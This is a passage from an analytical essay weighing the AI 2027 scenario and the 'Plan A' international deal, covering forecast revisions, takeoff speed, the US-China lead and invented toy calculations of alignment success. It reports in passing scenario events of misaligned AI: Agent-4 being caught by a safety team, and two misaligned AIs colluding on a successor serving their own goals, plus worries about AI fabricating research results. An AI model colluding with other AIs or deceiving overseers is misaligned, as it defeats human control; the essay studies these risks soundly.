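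The authors may not be far from this view. They admit to knowing much more about AI than about its politics, and they ask for variants that would be easier to agree on, such as partial rather than total research transparency. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says the plan is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, and that worse versions can develop into better ones. The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Arms control that begins with hotlines could take many years to mature, but in the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal.

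### Forecast or wish

Richard Ngo, who helped critique and improve the plan before publication, calls it an optimistic forecast. His objection, which he titles "Selective Optimism", is that readers cannot tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same problem about the Consortium, the international body that runs the regime and makes wise decisions throughout. Its author could not tell whether the team predicts this behaviour or hopes for it.

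The year in the title, for example, is when humans hand control of matters such as nuclear weapons to AI systems. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and according to Zvi the authors would too. Alexander says the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them have it. Someone who reads only the title could easily conclude that the authors want superintelligence by 2040, although they would accept a much later date.

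Ngo advised the team to remove all dates after the deal. Zvi disagrees, because the first complaint would then be that the plan had no dates. Thomas Larsen, the first-named co-author, points readers to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. This is a sensible correction, but few people read supplements. The dates before the handover are also part of the argument, because the safety work has to finish before the deal breaks down or a cheater could win.

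Ngo's criticism is most serious where a forecast depends on a hope. It is reasonable to assume that America adopts the plan, since any recommendation describes what happens if people follow it, but less reasonable to assume that America then carries it out wisely for ten years, because a test of the plan should examine how well it would be carried out. The estimate of hidden chips and the assumption that regulators slow algorithmic progress both have this problem.

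### What a plausible story can prove

The detail did make the assumptions easier to find. Davidson could calculate how fast things would move if the deal broke because a supplement gave yearly growth rates for computing power, and the critic could attack the lack of procedures because the authors had written out the phone call to Xi. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, says he has no idea whether the plan's premises about AI progress, alignment and the economy are right. But he was glad to see them stated clearly, and was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them.

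Outside readers did much of this work, however. The team found the gap in verification by writing, but Davidson identified the dry tinder, and the procedures were still missing at publication. Detail gives critics something to check, so its value as a test depends on whether capable critics check it. The political premise was easy to find because the authors stated it, not because the scenario was detailed. A scenario that assumed a wise government without saying so would have been much harder to criticise.

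Finding an assumption also doesn't show that it is true. The AI Futures Project says that a plausible story in which a policy works is not enough to make the policy good overall. It compares such a story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can reject a firm that has no blueprint, but she would not hire the first firm that has one. The story shows that at least one route to success exists, but not how likely that route is or whether another plan has a better one.

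Friedman reports that the authors individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this showed how hard the problem is. A low chance of adoption is a reason to prepare other plans as well, but it does not make the advice bad. The odds if governments do adopt the plan matter more for judging the advice, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk under the alternatives.

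According to Plan A, no rival plan has a public scenario of nearly the same depth. Its authors would like to see one for domestic regulation first, one for a treaty limiting chips, and one for a single international AGI project. Friedman's step-by-step arms control would be another good candidate. The writer would have to say what the hotlines and limited inspections achieve by 2030, and what each government does when the other's AI starts to do its own research. Until someone writes such scenarios, Plan A will appear to have more flaws than its rivals, partly because it is written out in more detail.

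## Whether the arrival date changes the recommendation

Plan A relies on inspection equipment that nobody has finished building, so its chance of success may depend on how many years remain before AGI. Yet Kokotajlo thought that moving AI 2027 back by a year would have changed none of its implications. Both claims could be true, as a small calculation shows.

### A calculation with no date in it

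Suppose that a policy succeeds if developers solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that nothing else counts. Let t be the months of safety work they fit in, and let m be the difficulty of alignment, also in months. The chance of success is

P = 1 − exp(−t/m)

The formula assumes that each month of work has the same chance of solving a problem that is still unsolved. If m is 6, that chance is about 15%, and the chance of solving the problem within six months of work is 63%.

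Each policy gives developers a different amount of time, t. Racing leaves them only u, the months available during a takeoff at full speed. Spending the lead gives them u + L, where L is the lead. A deal holds with probability h, and if it holds, it gives them u + 120, an extra decade. If the deal fails, the front-runner has lost its lead and has to race, so t falls back to u. The values u = 2, L = 3 and m = 6 are invented.

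| Policy | Months of safety work | Chance that alignment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 28% |
| Spend the lead | 5 | 57% |
| Deal, h = 0.3 | 122 if it holds, 2 if it fails | 50% |
| Deal, h = 0.6 | 122 if it holds, 2 if it fails | 71% |

In the base case (h = 0.3), the deal's 50% comes from a 30% chance of near-certain success and a 70% chance of falling back to the racer's 28%. Racing cannot come out ahead in this comparison because the formula assigns no value to beating China. Aschenbrenner would want to add the risk that China reaches superintelligence while America pauses. The table omits preparation because a government can combine it with any of the other policies.

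The formula does not include the year AGI arrives, so the recommendation is the same for 2027 and 2040 as long as the later date does not change u, L, m or h. This is the formal version of the defence of AI 2027's date.

The weak point of the defence is h, the probability that the deal provides ten more years. Under either policy, the first two months of work may solve alignment. If they do not, spending the lead provides three more months, with a 39% chance of success. The deal is therefore the better policy when h exceeds 1 − exp(−L/m), here 39%, and anything that moves h across that threshold reverses the recommendation.

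### How the date gets back in

A later date could raise h by giving engineers time to finish the inspection equipment. If AGI arrived in 2027, the two governments would have to sign an agreement they could not yet check, whereas by 2032 they might have tested the equipment for years. If the extra time raised h from 0.3 to 0.6, the best advice would switch from spending the lead to making a deal, even though takeoff, the lead and alignment had not changed.

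But more time does not always help a deal. The plan relies on only a few factories making advanced AI chips, and China is trying to build its own supply. A large Chinese chip industry would be harder for American inspectors to track and would shorten the lead America could use. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* describes the AI Futures Project's essay on why America wins as a prediction for the near future and an account of what could change it. Better algorithms would also let a secret project manage with fewer chips. Whether h rises or falls with time depends on whether inspection improves faster than evasion.

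Safety researchers would gain time before takeoff too. Their work would probably achieve less per month than work done during takeoff, since they would be studying weaker systems with less help from AI. If ten months of early work are worth one month during takeoff, an extra decade adds 12 months to t under every policy, and the chance of success becomes 90% for racing, 94% for spending the lead and 93% for a deal with h at 0.3. The order is unchanged because early work cuts every policy's chance of failure by the same proportion, but the gap between racing and spending the lead shrinks from almost 30 points to about 4. Someone who thinks a pause is as bad as a 10-point drop in the chance of success, because it might let China win, would pause in the base case and race after the extra decade.

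The arrival date also determines which administration makes the decision. In the 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the choice over Plan A falls to a president in 2028 or 2029, and a new presidential term begins in January 2029. If AGI arrives in 2027, the present administration has to decide. One participant in an online debate about timelines argued that the likelier superintelligence is before January 2029, the more people who work with political parties should specialise in Republicans. A change of president could sharply raise or lower h.

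An early date is also evidence of a faster takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that if AI fully automated coding within a year, this would suggest that the step had needed little extra computing power or algorithmic progress, and that the remaining steps to superintelligence would also need little. If AGI does not come soon, he expects progress to slow in the 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying their chips and research staff at the present rate. A reader who changes the date but holds u fixed therefore ignores that the two tend to move together.

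Governments can also act too early, and the harm depends on the policy. A country that races for AGI in 2027 but doesn't get it until 2040 has spent heavily and alarmed its rival for little benefit. If it instead signs a deal in 2027, it pays for inspections and loses any useful products the limits block, though the limits matter less if nobody was close to superintelligence.

A missed date can also damage credibility. When Kokotajlo's dates slipped in November 2025, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, argued that national policy rested on a date without sound analysis behind it, and that much of that policy needed rethinking. The AI Futures Project regards the year as replaceable, but some of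 the people it most needed to persuade did not. Officials who feel misled by one forecast may trust the next one less, which would lower h when a deal was most needed.

### What a decade's delay would change

The fullest argument that the date matters came before AI 2027, in Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security*, a response to *Situational Awareness* that Lawfare published in August 2024. Kannegieter argues that a later arrival would by itself change the right policy. If AGI is three years away, he writes, scientists have no time to develop enough new safety methods, and officials can justify almost anything to build it first, including nationalising the laboratories, restricting researchers from other countries and banning some large models. He accepts that an imminent threat might make such steps necessary, but says they could also stifle the collaboration that would solve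 the hard problems. He recalls the red scares, and how the domino theory, the Cold War belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, helped lead America into Vietnam.

If AGI comes a decade later, desperate measures become unnecessary because researchers can make progress on alignment, governments can build trust, and someone may find a new approach to AI. A ten-year delay would still put AGI well ahead of the average forecast in a survey of AI researchers. They gave AI a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060, and did not expect the same odds for all human labour until after 2100.

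In the calculation, his decade adds early safety work and raises h by building trust. The early work makes every policy safer, including racing, so it is a better argument against emergency measures than against racing itself. Only the rise in h clearly favours a deal. He also assumes that governments would use the time, but officials who believe they have until 2037 might do very little before 2035.

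Some of his technical reasons for expecting a delay have held up better than others. He wrote that language models cannot reason, and cited the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that a model cannot solve by recalling its training data. The best model score was then 43%, against a human average of 84%. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far above 43% on the first version of the test.

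He also doubted that Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling", such as having a model work through intermediate steps, would get around the limits of language models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that all four drivers of progress he named in March 2025 have kept working, including extra computation while a model answers and software that turns models into agents. Over the 18 months he scored, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is good evidence that sceptics misjudged the period, but it cannot show that the next 18 months will follow the same trend.

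The worry about data is harder to settle. Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality public text could run out around 2028, and warned that models' own errors would pollute what remained. In the conversation Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo treats models' inefficient use of data as the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to progress. He thinks it matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. If he is right, a shortage might delay AI that can do every job without delaying the automation of AI research, the step that starts takeoff.

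Kannegieter's doubts about reliability have held up best. He argued that an AI researcher that invents even a small share of its results would soon be building on its own fabrications. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than on the benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or benchmark extrapolations had implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail but is the source of the strongest recent evidence of acceleration.

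A ten-year delay would still change the advice, as he claims, but the case for expecting one is weaker than it was in 2024. By the same argument, if AGI is a year or two away, the emergency measures he feared become easier to defend.

### Policies meant for any date

Some advocates answer that a good policy should not need a forecast. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier development, argues that the risk has been too high and too close for years, and that most timeline updates are not relevant to any decision. The leader considers a plan that changes with every new forecast too fragile to be worth pursuing, and has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker but worse ones.

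Someone who cannot tell whether h is 0.3 or 0.6 can still choose between the policies without forecasting an arrival date. If h is 0.3, choosing the deal lowers the chance of success by about 7 percentage points compared with spending the lead. If h is 0.6, spending the lead lowers it by about twice as much compared with the deal, so the deal is the safer bet. But if h might be as low as 0.1, the deal's chance of success could be only 36%, which is 21 points worse than spending the lead, and spending the lead becomes the safer bet. Calling a policy robust therefore requires an assumption about how low h could be, which depends partly on the arrival date.

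Others in the same debate listed decisions that do depend on the date, such as when philanthropists should spend their money and whether a student should start a doctorate. One suggested that real decisions depend on whether AGI is 2, 5 or 20 years away, but often not on much finer distinctions. That seems right for most policies, except when a small difference in timing determines whether AGI arrives before or after an election.

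Campaigners also disagree about when to push for a pause. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that demanding one too early could ruin the chance of getting it at the pivotal moment, when AI is improving very fast. Defenders of early campaigning reply that political success brings more influence, and that people need time to get used to an idea before a crisis makes it urgent. The arrival date matters here because there is little point in saving political capital for a pivotal moment that is only months away.

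In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi proposes two tests for a plan. It is bad if it assumes more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, and also bad if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they do not. A treaty that waits for inspection equipment fails the first test unless something holds development back in the meantime. An emergency programme that cannot be sustained for ten years fails the second.

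### The model behind the 2027 date

Critics could attack AI 2027's date because the model behind it was public. In mid-2025 titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, defined as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

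The forecast started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave similar weight to a curve with a constant doubling time and one they called superexponential, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling on the superexponential curve took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. These intervals add up to at most 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon is infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

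Shrinking doubling times also hide disagreement. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. At 2,000 working hours a year, these horizons are about 16 and 10 doublings from 15 minutes. If each doubling took the same time, the two thresholds would be about 28 months apart. With shrinking doubling times, they are less than eight months apart, so an 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon hardly changes the date.

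titotal objected that the model had attached no uncertainty to the starting horizon or to the 10% figure, although the second was among its most influential inputs. He also found the reasons for the curve weak. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to. If so, titotal replied, the public record exaggerates the recent speed of progress, and the point counts against the curve. The team dropped that argument. It also conceded that a graph it had posted did not represent a typical run of the model.

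Lifland still defends the curve's general shape. He told AXRP that AI should eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point, and that someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one. He now gives about 90% weight to superexponential growth. But he also said that the exact shape is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the threshold. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed both problems as "huge weaknesses" of the method and came to prefer coding uplift, a measure of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

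titotal's critique gives good reason to distrust the model's precision, and the team's later admissions bear much of it out. It leaves the policy question open, because an unreliable date could be too late as easily as too early. For the calculation, the result is a wider spread of dates, and so a wider spread of h.

### How far the forecasts moved

The team's own dates moved later after publication and then earlier again. Comparing them takes care because the milestone keeps changing. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

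| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
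| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | The whole team expects it in 2027 |

The early 2026 forecasts are medians that Lifland gave AXRP. Marcus had taken the shift to later dates to mean that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. That overstated the change, since Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

In the next revision, which soon followed, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's newer data showed a faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter doubling times are based on measurements, but the lower horizon is a judgement about a threshold that nobody knows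 how to set.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities forecast in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates don't account for slower growth in chips and staff or for faster progress from automated research.

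The largest shift came in November 2026, mostly from a single report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

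*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which it says is five months ahead of AI 2027. That figure covers the overall pace of progress, whereas AI 2027's figures for Agent-1 and Agent-2 cover algorithms alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The update also tries several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

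There are reasons to be cautious about this revision. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also measured speed by scores on well-specified tests, which Naam thinks overstate what AI can do in messy work. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that people surprised by the report should have revised their forecasts months earlier. The team itself calls its analysis preliminary.

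### Whether the advice moved with the dates

The AI 2027 team's advice became more specific, not milder, when its forecasts moved later. In April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, AI 2027 recommended no particular policy. In early 2026 his median was 2030, and the team was already writing a scenario built around international coordination. Drafting it showed the team how much work a deal would need. By the time Plan A came out in July, Kokotajlo expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028.

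The advice about what to do first has changed more. By late July 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress and would slow with it. In November, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

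The goal is still a treaty, but a pause now has to come first. This fits the calculation, since a treaty that nobody can check yet has a low h, and a pause gives time to raise h. The pause requires companies to cooperate or a government to compel them.

A change of this size can matter even to someone who cares only about the deal's odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that h is 0.1 if AGI arrives within two years and 0.6 if it arrives later. The deal then beats spending the lead only if a late arrival is more than about 59% likely. A forecaster who moves from 90% to 80% on a late arrival should keep her advice, as the PauseAI campaigner would expect, but one who moves from 70% to 50% should change it or look for a way to raise h in the early case. Kokotajlo went from even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to thinking one likely in 2027, and his team responded by looking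 for a way to raise h in the early case.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI have stayed between 2028 and 2035 since April 2025, and the latest revision moves them earlier. Kannegieter's argument concerns a delay to about 2037. The revisions have been too small to show whether the team would still recommend a deal, or anything beyond preparation, if it expected AGI that late.

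## Takeoff speed and the size of the lead

A lead of a few months is decisive only if AI improves enormously within those months. *AI 2027* gives a speed-up for OpenBrain's algorithmic research at each stage of 2027, so a reader can work out how much progress the company makes in two months at each stage. A speed-up of 10 means that the company makes as much progress in one month as its human researchers would make in ten months without AI.

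| Month in the story | Speed-up | Progress made in two months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 months' worth |
| March 2027 | 4 | 8 months' worth |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 months' worth |
| August 2027 | 25 | about 4 years' worth |
| September 2027 | 50 | about 8 years' worth |

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August, and its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. When OpenBrain's safety team asks in September to shelve Agent-4, the company's leaders are weighing a pause against several years' worth of progress at the normal pace. If the speed-up had stalled at threefold, two months would have equaled only half a year of progress, and a pause would have set the company back about as much as a late product launch.

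The figures cover only algorithmic progress. In the story, computing power keeps growing at its usual pace and accounts for about half of normal progress, so when algorithms improve ten times faster, AI as a whole advances about five times faster.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and divides the progress after that into steps. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI or extra computing power, and how much AI would speed them up. Lifland illustrated the arithmetic on the AXRP podcast with the example that three years of human work at five times the speed takes three-fifths of a year.

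| Step | Time humans alone would need (median) | Speed-up, from start to end of the step | Forecast date of completion (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

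A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher, but perhaps only at AI research. The forecast's medians add up to 118 years of human work, which it fits into about 13 months. The scenario itself is faster and reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

The first speed-up is fivefold, much smaller than the coder's speed would suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland think coding would go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Surveys of AI researchers helped them set the later speed-ups. The human-only times are rougher. Lifland told AXRP that they were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Four outside forecasters from FutureSearch put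 the median for the first step at about six and a half months, compared with the team's three and a half.

So the one-year takeoff is the middle of a wide range. In the same interview, Lifland estimated that going from an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone, to superintelligence would take a median of two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten years.

### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

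In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Steve Newman works out what it would take for AI to speed up research about 2,500-fold, as it does by the end of the story. In his example, AI picks experiments that are ten times as informative, learns five times as much from each, avoids the bugs that waste half of them, and runs each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these gains would be remarkable, and the speedup would require something like all of them.

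He also doubts that the loop would start as easily as the story describes. If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and humans did the rest at their usual pace, research would go five times faster. Real AI takes time to do its share and does not add chips for experiments, so a fivefold speed-up requires automating much more than 80% of the work. Engineers also spend much of their time on tasks other than writing code, and companies have to automate those too before AI can help them much.

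The Inference Magazine reviewer of *AI 2027* thinks every laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, so extra coders would mostly wait for chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips for experiments per automated coder in March 2027. The reviewer would rather bet on a laboratory with a sixth as many coders and a fifth more chips for experiments. He expects a superhuman coder to make research between 20% and three times faster.

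A lower starting speed-up would make the takeoff much longer. If the speed-up stayed at its starting value throughout the first step, four years of human work would take about 10 months at a speed-up of 5, 16 months at 3 and 40 months at 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a few months for this step because they expect the speed-up to climb towards 25 along the way, but it would also climb more slowly from a lower start.

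Scott Alexander answers the objection about chips in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He accepts that experiments are a bottleneck, but says intelligence can still speed things up in many small ways when computing power is fixed, and that these gains compound. He lists some of these ways and cites the team's survey, in which researchers mostly said that many AI helpers would make their work "somewhat faster" on the same chips. The reviewer could accept that answer too, since "somewhat faster" fits his own range at least as well as it fits a fivefold speed-up.

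Newman's remaining assumptions affect what the resulting AI could do outside a laboratory as much as how fast it arrives. Today's systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. Lifland replies that large coding projects will teach AI fuzzier skills, such as noticing that it is on the wrong track, and that these will carry over to other jobs. The scenario also leaves almost no time to learn from real-world use. When Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, rented a parking lot in San Francisco, its idle cars honked at one another through the night, which nobody on the development team seems to have foreseen. An AI that became superhuman at biology or military strategy in a few months would have to do so with hardly any such lessons. If it couldn't, the front-runner might be far ahead in AI research for a year or more without a large military lead.

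### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better AI does better research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Lifland describes a newer takeoff model in which the balance between these two effects depends on two numbers. The first, M, measures how strongly better software improves AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. If software becomes ten times more efficient, research effort rises by a factor of 10^M. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A further tenfold gain in efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 10^β.

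Each tenfold gain then takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the one before. If M is greater than β, the gains come faster and faster until the ideas run out. If M is smaller, the gains keep coming but more and more slowly. Suppose β is 1, the first tenfold gain takes six months, and computing power is fixed.

| M | First four tenfold gains, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6, 3.8, 2.4, 1.5 | about 14 months |
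| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 6, 9.5, 15, 24 | about 4½ years |

The values are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is to M. Changing M by 20% in either direction makes the difference between a takeoff of about a year and one that lasts longer than a four-year presidential term. Lifland said that the most important input to M is how fast AI's research taste improves, and that essentially nobody had studied this in public. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the outcomes of experiments.

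He singles out research taste because faster coding alone has a limited effect. He recalled that if research taste and computing power stayed as they are, his model would allow only about a 15-fold speed-up, even with unlimited coding labour. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to whether a takeoff has begun, even if it reaches 100%.

The evidence from 2026 bears on how large the speed-up is, not on whether it can sustain itself. The team's November report, described in the previous section, estimated that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, as AI 2027 assumes, algorithmic research was going about 2.4 times as fast as normal. In the scenario, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic research by January 2027 and Agent-2 triples it, so the real speed-up was at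 least in line with the scenario.

This surprised the team in particular. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, in significant part because the team had come to expect smaller speed-ups before that point. The 2026 result suggests that they overcorrected. But a speed-up of 1.7 is compatible with every row of the table above. Lifland explains why by pointing to an error in the original timelines model. It assumed that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, software will keep improving twice as fast, but the pace falls again as ideas get harder to find, unless the AI keeps getting better at research. To tell the rows apart, researchers would need several such measurements and would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effects of more chips and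 staff.

### What a slower takeoff does to the advice

In the base case of the earlier calculation, racing leaves two months for safety work (u = 2), the lead is three months (L = 3) and the difficulty of alignment is six months (m = 6). The two months for safety work roughly matches AI 2027, in which OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in September and has its successor in November.

In the base case, spending the lead raises the chance of success by 28 percentage points compared with racing. The gain falls to 10 points with eight months for safety work and to about 1 point with 24 months, because the racer has had time to solve the problem. Someone who thinks a pause is as bad as a 10-point drop in the chance of success would pause in the base case but race if takeoff left more than about eight months for safety work.

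But she would be wrong to leave the 10 points unchanged. A pause is risky because a rival might use it to get ahead, and in a slow takeoff a rival makes much less progress in three months. Both the benefit and the risk of a pause shrink as takeoff slows, so the choice matters less, though the calculation doesn't show which shrinks faster. A government that expects a takeoff of several years can correct a wrong first choice, which it could not do within two months.

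Takeoff speed does not change how the deal compares with spending the lead. In the base case, the deal is the better choice if its chance of holding exceeds 39%, and that threshold depends only on the lead and the difficulty of alignment.

### How long a lead has to be

Suppose alignment is four times as hard as in the base case, so m is 24. Takeoff still leaves two months. The deal has a 30% chance of holding, and if it does, the extra decade makes success about 99% likely.

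| Policy | Chance that alignment succeeds |
|---|---|
| Race | 8% |
| Spend a 3-month lead | 19% |
| Deal | 35% |
| Spend a 12-month lead | 44% |

The order reverses when the lead reaches about eight and a half months, or about two months with m at 6. This calculation therefore supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead provides a margin for safety, but only if the leader uses that margin. He imagines a country with a healthy lead giving up perhaps six months of it. With m at 24, using six months gives a 28% chance of success, which is worse than the deal however long the lead is. Using all of a two-year lead would give a 66% chance, but few governments would willingly let a rival catch up.

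Estimates of the gap between the United States and China fall on both sides of these thresholds. One critic of Plan A put it at perhaps eight months in 2026. AI 2027 forecast a gap of six months in mid-2026, before the theft of Agent-2 cuts it to two. Harms thought China might have caught up by August 2027. If alignment is as easy as in the base case, a lead of six or eight months is ample, and the United States could use up part of it without a treaty. If alignment is four times as hard, the two policies tie at a lead of almost exactly eight months, and two months is far too short.

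None of these figures measures the lead that would matter during a takeoff. Outsiders can compare only released models, while the companies in the story are racing with models they keep to themselves. In the story, an open-weights model, one that anyone can download and run, matches OpenBrain's public Agent-0 by early 2026, and OpenBrain responds by releasing the stronger Agent-1.

The size of the lead also depends on whether it is a company's or a country's. In AI 2027, the other American companies release AI in July 2027 that approaches what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind OpenBrain, further than China is. If the field is closer, as Harms expects, only a government could use America's lead to slow down.

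The lead could also grow or shrink during the takeoff. In AI 2027, DeepCent has stolen Agent-2's weights but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20%. AI 2027 expects the gap to widen. If the Inference Magazine reviewer is right that chips for experiments set the pace of research, stolen weights would help China even less, and America's lead would depend more on its chips than on its secrets. But if much of the progress comes from a few ideas that one person can pass on in a conversation, an eight-month lead could vanish in a week.

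### Whether being first is decisive

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader has to turn its AI lead into military or political power before the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, where one side was 20 to 30 years ahead. At the pace of AI 2027, a two-month lead equals 20 years of progress once the speed-up passes 120-fold, which happens between September and November 2027. But that progress is in AI algorithms, and weapons need factories. In the story, the robot economy that could build them grows in 2028 and 2029.

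The rival gets a chance to catch up because the intelligence explosion runs into limits. In the paper's example, a speed-up of 100 would let AI do 5 to 10 years of research in 18 to 37 days and then run up against the same diminishing returns as human scientists. A rival that reached those limits three months later would close much of the gap. To benefit from its lead, the leader would have to act within those three months or find another round of improvements.

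Alexander thinks superintelligence would be decisive, as nuclear weapons are against a country without them. The leading country would have a strong incentive to use its advantage at once, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted America to do against the Soviet Union in 1947. A country about to come second would have an equally strong incentive to stop the leader. If America were three months from superintelligence and China six, China might consider bombing American data centres. Alexander adds that fear of coming second could also lead to a deal.

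Even if being first is decisive, racing makes sense only if the rival lets the leader finish, and a shorter lead makes that less certain. In AI 2027, the Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese data centres in the summer of 2027, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. China, which is behind, also asks for an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest.

The Inference Magazine reviewer doubts that AI would let the leading country impose its will, since new weapons would still have to overcome an existing nuclear deterrent, though he grants that believing in such an advantage might be enough to start an arms race. The plot of AI 2027 partly supports him. As Lifland tells it, America and China settle by agreement in both endings, although the American AI is ahead. In the race ending, the two misaligned AIs agree on a successor that serves the goals of both, so China's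 AI gets a share despite being behind. The leader probably gets better terms, but that is a much smaller advantage than being able to impose its will.

### If defence improves too

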